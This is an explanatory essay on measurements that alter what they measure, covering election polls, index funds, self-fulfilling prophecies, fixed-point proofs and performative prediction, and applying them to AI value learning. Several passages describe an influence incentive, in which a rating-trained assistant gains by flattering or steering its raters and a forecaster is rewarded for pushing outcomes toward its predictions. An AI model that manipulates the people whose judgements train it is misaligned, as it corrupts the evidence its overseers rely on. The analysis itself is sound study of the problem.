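# Measuring Values That React to Measurement: Lessons from Opinion Polls and Markets for AI

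## Measurements that change what they measure

Reflexivity occurs when beliefs about a situation change the situation, which in turn changes the beliefs. Opinion polls are a familiar example. People read a poll of how they mean to vote, and some of them then vote differently or stay at home. Similarly, adding a share to a stock index can move the share's price. An AI system that learns people's values may change those values if the same people also consult it. Sociologists set out the basic idea in the 1930s and 1940s, and economists and political scientists have since tried to measure it.

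The French presidential election of 2017 offers a fairly clean example. French law forbids French media to release exit polls (surveys of people who have just voted) before the polling stations close. Belgian and Swiss media are not bound by this ban, so they publish early and attract web traffic from France. In the second round they did so at an unusual time and with unusual confidence. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* compares turnout at different hours of that day, between the two rounds and with previous elections, and reports a fall of around 3 to 4 percentage points after the exit polls came out. Emmanuel Macron's margin was far too wide for the missing votes to change who won, but the exit polls still changed the vote they were measuring.

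Two quantities help describe such an effect. The *unpublished level* is what the quantity would have been if the figure had not been published. In the French case, it is the turnout France would have had if the Belgian and Swiss newsrooms had waited. Nobody can observe this level once the figure is out, so the French estimate relies on data from earlier hours and earlier elections. The *response slope*, written k, is the number of points by which the measured quantity moves when the published figure is one point higher. Suppose a candidate would finish on 42% if the newspapers printed a poll putting her at 40%, and on 44% if they printed 50%. Raising the published figure by ten points raises her result by two, so k is 0.2. A positive slope indicates a bandwagon effect, in which support rises because an option looks popular, and a negative slope indicates an underdog effect.

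The two quantities can differ, though they are easy to confuse. The same candidate might have won 45% with no poll at all, if publishing any figure persuades some of her supporters that their votes are not needed. The French estimate compares publication with no publication, so it measures the distance from the unpublished level. It does not give the slope, which would require data on voters who had seen different figures.

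### Predictions that make or unmake themselves

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Merton (1948), is the classic statement of the problem. A self-fulfilling prophecy begins as a false description of a situation and prompts behaviour that makes the description true. Merton imagines a solvent, well-run bank in 1932 that is rumoured to be failing. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, others see the queue and join it, and within two days the bank has failed. By contrast, he notes, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. In a footnote he describes the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that prevents it from coming true and is now usually called a self-defeating prediction.

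Merton's requirement that the belief start out false is a problem, because there is not always a fact that could make it false. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, replaces it with a counterfactual test. For example, a teacher believes that a pupil is gifted and gives her harder material and more encouragement, and the pupil does well. If she would have done badly had the teacher believed her mediocre, the belief was "false or arbitrary" and created its own evidence. If she would have done well regardless, the belief merely reflected the facts. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved get the causation backwards and take the outcome as proof that the belief was right. Self-fulfilling prophecies are hard to detect because they look like accurate beliefs to the people involved, and the prophet, as Merton observed, can point to what happened as evidence.

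A fabricated poll comes close to an accidental version of Biggs's test, because figures based on nobody's answers can have an effect only by being published. In June 2026 a new American firm, Wedgewood Polls, released a survey of Michigan's Democratic primary for the US Senate. According to WJR's *Mallory McMorrow Claims Fake Polling Hurt Campaign* (2026), it showed Abdul El-Sayed on 46%, Haley Stevens on 39% and Mallory McMorrow on 9%. McMorrow left the race on 5 July. In October the firm admitted that it had fabricated most of its results, and Jackson (2026), in *Michigan pollsters react to fake polling scandal*, reported that the data in the June survey were not real. McMorrow says that donations dried up after the poll and that reporters pressed her to withdraw. She may well be right, but this is her own account. Campaigns lose donors for many reasons, and settling the question would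 require knowing how her fundraising would have gone without the poll.

Many false figures don't come true. Another fake firm, Median Strategies, reported that Francesca Hong led David Crowley by 23 points in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, when most observers already considered her the favourite. Crowley won by half a point, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026). The poll may have had no effect on the race, so the result doesn't show that the prediction was self-defeating.

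The first round of the 2002 French presidential election is a better candidate for self-defeat. Jean-Marie Le Pen beat the prime minister, Lionel Jospin, to a place in the runoff, which no poll had predicted. Critics quoted in The Irish Times' *French pollsters wary after Le Pen's surprise win* said the polls had made a runoff between Jospin and Jacques Chirac look certain, which added to a record abstention rate of 28.4% and let Le Pen through. The mechanism is plausible and fits what happened in 2017. But the critics had no estimate of how the vote would have gone without published polls, and the result would have looked the same if the polls had simply been wrong.

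### Three routes from the figure to the thing

Most of the cases so far involve people who see a figure and react to it, and not all of these people are voters. In prediction markets, traders bet on events and the price serves as a public probability. Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point* that, under some conditions, these prices coordinate donors, journalists and institutions as well as voters, in ways that can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. If McMorrow's account is right, the Michigan poll had its effect mainly through donors and reporters, and the outcome could change without any primary voter changing her mind.

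A measurement can also affect what it measures through institutions that follow it by rule. An index fund promises its investors the return of a particular stock index, so it holds the shares on the index's list. When the index provider adds a share, the fund buys it, even if the fund's managers think the company is overpriced. Demand for the share can therefore rise without anyone changing their opinion of the company. Polls have a weaker version of this effect, because polling averages take in new surveys and give them added authority, even when the people who run the averages try to be careful. *'It's Misinformation'* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that *The New York Times* questioned Wedgewood about its sampling, weighting and funding, and received answers, before it used the firm's data. After the admission, the *Times* removed 15 Wedgewood surveys from its tracker, and the election-results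 company Decision Desk HQ removed 17, according to *'It killed us'* (Shmilovitz, 2026).

Finally, a measurement can change what it measures because the measurer, or someone able to tamper with the measurement, gains from moving the quantity. Free Systems' *When Predictions Become News* sketches how this might work in an election market. A manipulator buys a candidate's contracts, which raises the price. Voters who hear the odds on the news sense momentum and shift toward the candidate, and the price rises again. The fake Median Strategies polls seem not to have been a scheme of this kind, though many people suspected one when the polls were exposed. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) cites two people with knowledge of the creator's account on the betting site Kalshi, who said the company had found no bets on the races concerned. Kalshi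 also says its markets barely reacted to the polls, but it sells election markets and so has an interest in saying this.

Polls influence votes mainly through the people who read them, and partly through institutions. A reputable pollster gains by being right and has little reason to push the vote in any direction. Indices influence share prices mainly through institutions, although investors may also read inclusion as good news about a company. The index provider is not usually trying to raise the price.

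AI systems involve all three. People read a chatbot's answers and may adopt the views in them. Companies act on what they have learned about their users: a developer whose data favour short, confident answers will ship a model that gives short, confident answers to everyone, and people get used to them. And the training itself can supply the gain. A system that training rewards for high ratings does better if its answers improve, but it also does better if its raters become easier to please, and nobody has to intend the second for training to reinforce it. (The technical name for this is an influence incentive, and the models of it come later.)

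### How AI systems learn values from populations

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to continue text. This makes it fluent but doesn't make it helpful or decent, so developers then train it on several kinds of evidence of what people want.

The best-known form is the pairwise rating. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. From many thousands of such choices the developer fits a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. The usual assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

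P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean an even split. If A leads by one point, about 73% of raters choose it, and if it leads by two points, about 88% do. The developer fits the reward model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model stands in for the raters, who could never read so many answers.

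Behavioural logs are cheaper and far larger. They record what users did, such as which video they watched to the end, whether they copied an answer or asked again, and whether they came back the next day. Recommender systems, which pick the next post or video to show, learn largely from such records. Users don't have to answer any questions, so the logs contain no statements of what they wanted. The logs also cover only choices among the items the system selected.

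A developer can survey a representative sample of people on topics such as free speech or medical risk, then train or test a model against the spread of answers. Organised public input gives participants a role closer to drafting. A panel proposes rules for the system's conduct, discusses them and votes, and the developer turns the rules that win broad support into written principles for training. Both methods reach people whom paid rating work leaves out, but they are slow, and few people take part compared with the number who use the product.

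In each of these forms, the people who supply the evidence may already have been using the systems that will learn from it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, describe the general loop, in which human data train the models, the models shape what people do, and what people do trains the next models. They distinguish this loop from model collapse, in which models trained on other models' text gradually lose information about the original human distribution. A developer can fight model collapse by filtering out machine-written text or by paying for fresh human writing. Neither remedy stops the loop through people, because someone can write a sentence unaided and still express a judgement that a chatbot helped to form. In the terms used above, the unpublished level is what people would have valued without the system, and there may soon be nobody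 left from whom to sample it.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno offer no new data for their argument. They grant that studies have not yet shown people handing over consequential decisions on a wide scale, and that most existing work records intentions or self-reported use, so the size of the loop is an open question. An example with invented numbers shows how the loop could run through a reward model. Suppose that raters at first split evenly between a blunt answer and a flattering one, and the reward model scores the two equally. The developer releases an assistant that happens to flatter. A year later the raters, who use it at home, prefer the flattering answer 73% of the time. The developer refits the reward model, which now scores the flattering answer one point higher, and the next assistant flatters more. The formula does not account for how the raters came by their preference. The new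 assistant will also do well with those raters, and its developer will be tempted to take this as proof that the first reading was correct, an error that Biggs includes in his definition.

AI systems can also influence the other forms of evidence. A log records clicks on a menu that the system composed. A survey respondent may have discussed the issue with a chatbot the evening before. A member of a public panel may ask a chatbot to help word a proposal, and everyone else then votes on that wording.

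### Four kinds of change

Ratings or poll answers can shift after a figure or a system appears without any change in values. Such a shift has at least four possible explanations, and researchers can rarely distinguish them from the numbers alone.

People may have come to value something different. For example, a man asks a chatbot whether to take a better-paid job far from his ageing parents. Its answers give more weight to his career, he finds them sensible, and a year later he weighs other choices the same way without asking. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno call this implicit value transmission, and they think the danger is that users mistake value-laden advice for neutral information. Such a change isn't necessarily bad, since people also change their values for good reasons, sometimes on good advice. The unpublished level is a baseline for measuring influence, and not necessarily what people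 ought to want.

Or they may have changed only what they say. For example, a woman might read that 80% of her neighbours favour a new law, tell the next interviewer that she has no opinion, and vote against it in secret. A system trained on the interviews would wrongly learn that she tolerates the law, an error that training on the ballots would avoid.

The group of people who answer can change even if no individual's opinion does. For example, nobody had to switch candidates for turnout to fall in France in 2017. Similarly, if users who dislike a chatbot's manner stop using it, its average rating rises even though no one likes it more than before.

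People may also act strategically, choosing something other than their favourite to get a result they want. Tactical voting was common in New Zealand's election of November 2026. A party there needs 5% of the party vote, or a constituency win, to enter parliament on its share of the vote, so people deciding whether to support a small party care a great deal about whether it looks likely to reach 5%. The pollster David Farrar (2026) listed the advice voters were getting in *Tactical voting adds to polling uncertainity*. Some campaigners told left-wing voters to back the Opportunity party to help it reach 5%, and others told them not to, because it might then side with the centre-right National Party. Supporters of Te Pāti Māori were told to give their party votes elsewhere, and even some of its own members of parliament were doing so. A voter who switches to Opportunity on such advice may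 still want the same government she wanted a month earlier. A system that inferred her values from her ballot would record a new enthusiasm for Opportunity, and would be wrong again at the next election, once the poll that made her vote useful had changed.

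## When a published figure can come true

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded roughly that a published economic forecast could be right only by luck. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, he held that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that altered the outcome, and that better statistics could not prevent this. If a forecaster published a new figure to allow for the reaction, people would react to that one too, and so on without end.

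Two 1954 papers found a gap in this argument. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered prices, while Herbert Simon considered bandwagon and underdog effects in election forecasts. They argued that a forecaster who knows how people will respond to every figure she might publish can look for one that their response makes true, instead of adjusting her forecast step by step. Such a self-consistent figure is a fixed point in mathematical terms, a number that the response turns into itself.

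### The proof for a single figure

R(x) is the percentage of the vote that a candidate gets when the published figure is x. The proof assumes that R(x) lies between 0 and 100, which is always true of vote shares but not of prices. It also assumes that R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the published figure never makes the result jump.

1. Let g(x) = R(x) − x, the gap between the result and the published figure. A figure is self-consistent when its gap is zero.
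2. Suppose the newspapers publish 0. The result cannot be below 0, so g(0) is zero or positive. If it is zero, then 0 is self-consistent and the search is over.
3. Suppose they publish 100. The result cannot be above 100, so g(100) is zero or negative. If it is zero, then 100 is self-consistent.
4. In the remaining case the gap is positive at 0 and negative at 100. R has no jumps, so g has none either, and a continuous quantity that goes from positive to negative passes through zero on the way. At that point R(x) = x.

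Simon made the argument by drawing a square with the published figure along the bottom and the result up the side. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge that stays inside the square must touch the diagonal, where figure and result are equal. For several quantities at once, such as the shares of five parties, the 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map of a solid ball (or anything of that general shape) into itself leaves at least one point where it was.

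*Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (Rochberg, 1967) quotes Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion that correct public prediction is possible if correct private prediction is. A private prediction is one the forecaster keeps to herself, so it forecasts the unpublished level. The theorem therefore doesn't help a pollster with a bad sample. Grunberg and Modigliani also call their two conditions "sufficient, though not necessary", since a response with a jump in one place may still meet the diagonal in another.

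The proof also doesn't show what the self-consistent figure is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to find it, the forecaster would have to know the whole response function, including how much people will believe her, and that she may never learn it.

A worked example makes this concrete. Take a candidate whose unpublished level u is 55. Before any poll, people expect her to get 50%, so their prior belief r is 50. When a poll gives her x, her support becomes

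support = u + k(x − r)

Here k is the response slope, and a poll at 50 tells people nothing new and moves nobody. (This leaves out any effect that publication has whatever the figure.) Setting support equal to x and solving gives the self-consistent figure:

x* = (u − kr) / (1 − k)

Rothschild and Malhotra's *Public opinion polls self fulfilling prophecies* (2014) describes an experiment that gives k = 0.135. With that value, the self-consistent figure is 55.8. With k = 0.5, it is 60.

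The formula also shows the risk of guessing the slope. Suppose a forecaster believes that k is 0.5 and publishes 60, but k is really 0.135. The candidate gets 56.35%, so the forecast is off by 3.65 points. If she had ignored the reaction and published 55, she would have been off by about 0.7.

### Whole votes and sudden jumps

In 1982 the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert made three objections to Simon's proof. He argued that Simon had treated votes as a continuous variable, which they are not, and had assumed that mathematics alone can establish facts about the world, even if only about what is possible. He also called the proof redundant, because everyone already knew from experience that a published election forecast can turn out to be right. Simon replied the same year and returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). The cosmologist John Barrow repeated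 the first objection in his book *Impossibility*. A reviewer wrote that the objection missed the point entirely, and Barrow answered in a 1998 letter to *The Times Higher Education Supplement* that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete things like choices.

Barrow is right about the theorem, but the fact that people cast whole votes barely weakens the conclusion. Suppose the pollster publishes figures to a tenth of a point, and that changing the figure by a tenth never moves the result by more than d points. If the published figure is 0, the result cannot be below it, and if the figure is 100, the result cannot be above it. Somewhere in that range there must be two neighbouring figures such that publishing the lower one gives a result at or above it, and publishing the higher one gives a result at or below it. The gap between result and figure changes by at most d + 0.1 from one to the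 other, so at least one of the two misses by no more than half that amount. In the example with k = 0.5, d is 0.05, so some figure is right to within 0.075 of a point. Whole votes may prevent any figure from being exactly right, but in an electorate of a million they change this margin by only about a ten-thousandth of a point, which no pollster could notice.

If a small change in the published figure can make the result jump, there may be no figure that comes true. Suppose a small party is running in a country with a 5% threshold, like New Zealand. If the last poll puts the party below 5%, more sympathisers vote for it to rescue it, and it gets 6%. If the poll puts it at 5% or more, some decide it is safe and vote for someone else, and it gets 4%. No published figure comes true, and the pollster will be wrong by at least one point. Even a large electorate can produce a jump like this if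 the voters all respond to the same threshold.

The other two objections are weaker. Grunberg and Modigliani were answering an argument that people's reactions *must* falsify every public forecast, and one consistent case in which they don't is enough to refute it. They did not deduce from mathematics that forecasts come true. Whether real responses are continuous remains a factual question, though they thought that responses normally are. Past successes are also weaker evidence that the result is redundant than Aubert supposed, because voters may have ignored the polls that came true, and the 1954 result covers forecasts that people do react to.

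### Accurate polls that moved the vote

The candidate in the earlier example has an unpublished level of 55. If k is 0.5 and a pollster publishes 60, she wins exactly 60%. The poll was correct, but publishing it added five points to her share. Someone who sees only the two matching numbers cannot tell this election from one in which she had 60% all along and nobody read the polls.

A more scrupulous pollster might publish 55, the share the candidate would have had without a published poll. The candidate then wins 57.5%, so the poll appears to have been off by 2.5 points even though it measured the unpublished level perfectly. Comparing a published figure with the outcome is therefore a poor test of influence, and in this example it makes the pollster who influenced the vote more look more accurate. The self-consistent figure is harmless if people's prior belief is already correct (u = r),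 because it then equals the unpublished level whatever the slope.

If the slope is steep enough, several different figures can come true. When k is 1.2 and support is capped at 0 and 100, the formula gives a self-consistent figure of 25, so a pollster could publish 25% for a candidate with 55% support and be exactly right. A published figure of 0% or 100% would also come true. This is implausible for an election, but it resembles the bank run that Merton described.

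### Publishing again after each reaction

Pollsters do not solve equations for the self-consistent figure. They ask people again and publish the new answer. In the simplest version of this, each poll measures support as the previous one left it, and voters respond to each new figure by the same formula. The distance from the self-consistent figure is then multiplied by k at every round:

distance after t rounds = kᵗ × (distance at the start)

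The table shows what follows when the first poll gives the candidate her unpublished 55%.

| Slope k | Self-consistent figure | Next three figures | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 55.8 | 55.7, 55.8, 55.8 | settles almost at once |
| 0.5 | 60 | 57.5, 58.8, 59.4 | climbs steadily to 60 |
| −0.5 | 53.3 | 52.5, 53.8, 53.1 | settles, overshooting each time |
| −1 | 52.5 | 50, 55, 50 | alternates for ever |
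| −1.2 | 52.3 | 49, 56.2, 47.6 | swings ever wider |
| 1.2 | 25 (also 0 and 100) | 61, 68.2, 76.8 | runs away to 100 |

Repeated publication converges when the slope k lies between −1 and 1. Outside that range, the 1954 proof still guarantees that a self-consistent figure exists, but republishing does not lead to the one strictly between 0 and 100 unless the first poll happens to match it. With a slope of −1.2, the swings grow until the published figures alternate between 0 and 100, even though a published figure of 52.3 would have come true.

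Rochberg also suggests adding up the levels of such reactions as a power series. If a president predicts a fall in share prices, some investors believe him and sell, others sell because they expect the believers to sell, and so on through endless levels. In the example with k = 0.5, the poll's surprise of 5 points adds 2.5 points of support. The next poll reports that gain, which adds another 1.25 points. Each addition is half the previous one, and their total approaches 5 points. When k is 1 or more, the terms don't shrink and the series has no finite sum.

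The slope depends on who the voters are. Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, and "trackers", who do the same as they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. In his model, people also revise their expectations after each mistake. He finds that with enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe her. If everyone is a tracker and believes her fully, a public forecast can come true even when no correct private forecast was available, because her announcement creates the outcome.

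### Prediction by models that change their data

Machine learning researchers long assumed that a model's predictions do not change the data it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) dropped that assumption. One of its examples is a bank whose model predicts that an applicant is likely to default. The bank therefore charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

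Their central device is the *distribution map*. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that fix its predictions. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when someone deploys the model θ. In the election example, θ is the published figure x and D(x) is the electorate after it has read the poll. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) gives the penalty when model θ meets data point z. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

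PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

A model is *performatively stable* if it does at least as well as any other model would on the data it has produced. Such a model corresponds to the self-consistent figure, and a developer who retrains it on fresh data gets the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of all models, where each model's risk is measured on the data that model would itself produce.

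A developer can use current data to test whether a model is stable, but not whether it is optimal. To test for stability, she fits the best model to the data and sees whether it beats the one in use. Testing for optimality would also require knowing how people would have reacted to a different model, which current data don't show. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

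Retraining means repeatedly fitting the best model to the data that the last model produced. Whether it settles depends on how strongly the data react to the model. Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map ε-sensitive if changing the model by some amount never shifts the data by more than ε times that amount. They measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. They also require the loss to be γ-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola of curvature γ, so each dataset has a single best model. It must also be β-smooth, meaning that moving a data point by one unit changes the slope of the loss by at most β.

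Given these, retraining converges to a unique stable point if

ε < γ / β

Suppose two versions of a model differ by one unit and the data they produce differ by at most ε. This difference in the data changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most εβ/γ. After retraining, the two versions therefore differ by at most εβ/γ, and if this is below 1, repeated retraining shrinks the difference toward zero.

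The election example is a special case. Score each vote 100 if it goes to the candidate and 0 if it doesn't, and predict every vote with the single number x. Under the loss ½(z − x)², the best number for any electorate is its mean, so retraining is the same procedure as repeated publication. The slope of this loss is x − z, which changes by one unit for each unit of x or z, so γ and β are both 1. Raising the published figure by one point shifts k percent of the votes by 100 each, an average movement of |k|. Sensitivity ε is therefore |k|, and the general condition reduces to an absolute slope below 1, just as in the table. (Models of lock-in, the lasting entrenchment of a value through such feedback, turn on a similar threshold.)

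A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), still presents this condition as the basic result, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) builds on the same assumptions. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of these assumptions is missing. In one counterexample, the loss is linear in θ. The only stable point is 0, but from any other start retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however weak the reaction. This limits what the theorem can offer chatbot developers, because the losses of large neural networks are not convex in their parameters.

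It also assumes that the data depend only on the model now in use. The table reflects the same assumption, because it holds people's prior belief at 50 in every round. But voters remember the last poll, and when a developer replaces a chatbot, someone who has used it for a year does not return to the habits she had before. Later researchers have extended the framework to data that carry over from one round to the next.

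### Why accuracy can reward influence

Suppose a forecaster earns her pay by predicting individual votes, with a penalty equal to the squared error. Write her published figure x and the candidate's actual share p as fractions, and score each vote 1 or 0. Her average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (p − x)²

The first term reflects how hard single votes are to predict. It is largest in an even race and zero in a unanimous one. The second term is her error on the overall share. If x did not affect p, she could not change the first term and would publish x = p. But p depends on x, so she may be able to reduce the first term by publishing a figure that makes the race more lopsided.

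With k = 0.135, the self-consistent figure of 55.78% has no miss at all. The figure with the lowest penalty is nevertheless 56.85%. Publishing it raises the actual share to 55.92%, so the forecaster overstates the candidate's support by almost a point, and still does better than with the accurate figure. Perdomo and colleagues work out the same case as a biased coin whose bias depends on the predicted score. With a prior belief of 50 and an unpublished level of 55, their formulas become

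stable figure = 50 + 5/(1 − k)

optimal figure = 50 + 5/(1 − 2k)

The forecaster has an incentive to publish a figure closer to certainty, whichever candidate that favors. If the unpublished level had been 45, the optimal figure would have been about 43, and the forecaster would have gained by understating the candidate's support.

At this slope the reward is tiny. The average penalty falls from 0.24666 to 0.24658, about one part in three thousand, which is too small for any real pollster to detect through the noise. But the reward grows quickly with the slope, and from k = 0.45 upward the best figure to publish is 100%. At k = 0.5, publishing 100% raises the actual vote to 80%, so the forecaster is wrong by twenty points, yet her penalty drops from 0.24 to 0.20. Retraining would have converged to the accurate 60% at this slope, so convergence is not evidence that accuracy and honesty coincide.

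Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal points cannot be far apart when the reaction is weak. For votes and squared error, their bound on the distance is 200 × k percentage points. In the first example, the bound is 27 points, while the true distance is about 1. In the second, the bound is the whole scale, while the true distance is 40. The bound therefore guarantees that the points are close only when the slope is very small.

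Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to lower performative risk: *learning*, which fits the model to people as they are, and *steering*, which moves people to where the model predicts better. In the first example, raising the forecast from 55.78 to 56.85 makes it fit the existing electorate slightly worse, which adds 0.00011 to the risk. It also makes the electorate easier to predict, which reduces the risk by 0.00020. The forecaster's overall risk therefore falls, even without any intent to persuade.

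Whether the forecaster discovers this depends on how she chooses her figure. If she only refits it to the latest data, she stops at the stable point and never learns that a more extreme figure would have scored better. If she tries different figures and keeps whichever scores best after publication, she will move toward the optimal one. A developer who releases several versions of a system and keeps the one with the best results does the same, and the objective then contains an influence incentive. The forecaster would have no reason to go beyond the self-consistent figure if her penalty depended only on the overall share, because the p(1 − p) term would disappear.

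### Learning from people who have already reacted

So far the forecaster has seen the whole population. Usually she has only a sample, and often the people in it are the ones who have been reacting to her forecasts. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how far a model trained on such people can describe others. Their example is a company that tests a routing app on drivers in San Francisco and wants to know how it will perform across the Bay Area.

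They first let only the sample react, and bound how much worse the retrained model can be on the original, unaffected population than the best model available. In its simplest form the bound is

(terms that shrink as n grows) + C × (m/n) × (1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(T−2))

Here n is the sample size, m is the largest number of its members who change in any one round, T is the number of times the developer has trained the model, ρ measures how strongly reactions compound, and C is a constant. Ordinary sampling error shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, but the middle part of the bound does not if a fixed share of people keeps reacting, because m then grows in proportion to n. With each retraining, the bound grows exponentially if ρ is above 1, grows steadily if ρ equals 1, and levels off if ρ is below 1.

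Rodemann and colleagues call this a trade-off between changing a population and learning from it. When the wider population also reacts, the worst case is that people in the sample do what the model predicts and everyone else does the opposite. The sample's behavior then makes the model look better with every retraining. In the routing example, the San Francisco drivers follow the app and drivers elsewhere avoid whatever it recommends.

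The researchers illustrated the size of the bounds with records from the German Federal Employment Agency. Job centres there may use a prediction of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and if the training works, the prediction turns out false. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816, or about 3%, had at least one change in their recorded details after 14 days. With 95% probability, the model's error on the original population would exceed its training error by no more than 0.3, on a scale where guessing fifty-fifty scores 0.69. Ordinary sampling accounts for about 0.01 of that margin, and the reaction to predictions accounts for the other 0.29. The researchers present this only as an illustration because applying the bounds properly would require records of past predictions, which are rarely available. Some of the 1,816 would surely have changed without any prediction.

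In a second exercise, with 41,585 people, they simulated sending between 1% and 50% of the sample to training courses that always worked. The guarantee, an upper limit on the prediction error, became weaker as more people took part. They conclude that the predictions become less reliable, but this goes a little beyond what they showed, because their deliberately cautious limit can rise while the error itself stays the same.

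The practical advice follows from the mathematics and is perhaps the most useful part. A developer who doesn't know how people react gets the tightest guarantee from the first model, fitted before anyone had responded to it. Each later sample shows how many people changed, which helps to estimate how the wider population will respond. So she should keep the original model and treat the later data as evidence about her own influence. The proof assumes that the predictions had not yet affected the people in the first sample, and a chatbot developer may no longer be able to find such people.

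## Experiments that show people polls and popularity counts

Researchers can test how a poll result or popularity count affects people who have already seen other polls, as long as they randomly choose which figure each person sees. Random assignment spreads earlier influences about evenly across the groups, so any difference in their answers comes from the figure or from chance. Researchers can then use statistics to estimate how large a difference chance alone would be likely to produce.

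Asking people how popular they think a policy is doesn't work nearly as well, because they tend to assume that others agree with them. In a side study, Rothschild and Malhotra, the source of the 0.135 slope used in the examples above, asked people how popular three policies were and how much they supported each one. Each extra point of perceived popularity went with 0.74 to 1.00 more points of support. When the researchers instead chose the popularity figures at random, the average effect was less than a fifth as large.

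### A slope from 234 Americans

In the main experiment, the polling company YouGov interviewed 234 Americans online in the winter of 2011–12. Respondents first gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that they would vote for each of three policies in a referendum: withdrawing troops from Afghanistan, more free trade agreements and public financing of elections. They then answered fifteen unrelated questions, meant to make it harder to repeat their first answers from memory. Next, they read that a certain percentage of Americans supported each policy, according to an average of the best available polls, and gave their probability again. In fact, a computer had picked the percentage at random from the multiples of 5 from 20 to 80, with a different number for each policy. The researchers gave respondents the true figures only at the end.

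People who saw 80% ended up 8.1 points more supportive, on average, than people who saw 20%. Dividing that difference by the 60 points between the two figures gives the response slope.

| Policy | Shift in support, 20% to 80% | Slope k | 95% range for k |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 8.1 | 0.135 | 0.06 to 0.21 |
| Free trade | 13.5 | 0.225 | 0.08 to 0.37 |
| Afghanistan | 6.3 | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.24 |
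| Public financing | 3.5 | 0.06 | −0.08 to 0.20 |

Only free trade shows a statistically significant effect on its own, but the experiment is weak evidence that the issues differ. The effect was 10 points larger for free trade than for public financing, with a standard error of about 6, so the gap could easily be luck. Rothschild and Malhotra still conclude that the bandwagon effect depends heavily on the issue, and they offer sensible reasons why free trade might be special. It did not divide Republicans from Democrats, more people started near 50, and people had little idea what others thought (the median guess was exactly 50%, against 71% for Afghanistan and 35% for public financing).

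The comparison between people is more convincing. Respondents who started near 0 or 100 moved less, and the difference was highly significant. The fitted slope was about 0.31 for someone who started at 50 and about zero for someone who started at either end, so the average of 0.135 describes few people. That average would be higher for a question nobody had thought about and lower in an electorate of loyal voters.

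Using 0.135 as *the* slope also requires some assumptions. Dividing by 60 assumes that going from 20% to 30% has the same effect as going from 45% to 55%. Rothschild and Malhotra found that curved responses fitted no better, but with 234 people they could have missed a jump at a majority or at an electoral threshold. Respondents saw one figure once and answered straight afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasted. The estimate also depends on respondents believing the false figures, some of which were far from the truth. Because every respondent saw a figure, the experiment measures the slope but not the distance from the unpublished level, while the French turnout estimate does the reverse.

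Taken at face value, the slope is small. A poll that overstates support by three points would raise actual support by about 0.4 points.

### The number and the story around it

Researchers have since run much larger trials on parties instead of policies. Van der Meer, Hakhverdian and Aaldering (2016), in *Off the fence, onto the bandwagon?*, showed real poll results from the preceding weeks to a cross-section of the Dutch electorate (23,421 people). Plain results did not affect how people intended to vote, but results that emphasized a party's growth slightly raised its support. Undecided people did not react more than the rest, which fits poorly with the American finding about people in the middle.

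In six British survey experiments with more than 14,000 participants, the political scientist Matthew Barnfield found that people expected more of a party whose polls had risen than of one with the same support and no such rise. This held even when the rise was well within the polls' margin of error. He measured what people expected to happen, which is only the first step toward changing a vote. But if voters do react to trends, a single slope can't fully describe their response, because they would respond differently to a party on 20% depending on whether it had been on 18% or 22% the week before.

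Dahlgaard, Hansen and colleagues (2017), in *How Election Polls Shape Voting Behaviour*, tested how news about polls affected 3,011 Danes. Four groups each read a realistic but invented newspaper article, with a graph and comments from a political science professor, and a fifth group read nothing. Each article reported one of four changes: the Social Democrats, then at about 21%, had gained or lost five points, or the small Conservative party, at about 4%, had gained or lost two. For both parties, people who read about a gain were significantly more likely to say they would vote for the party than people who read about a loss. Compared with reading no article, reading about a gain increased stated support and reading about a loss made no clear difference, but the sizes of the two effects did not differ significantly.

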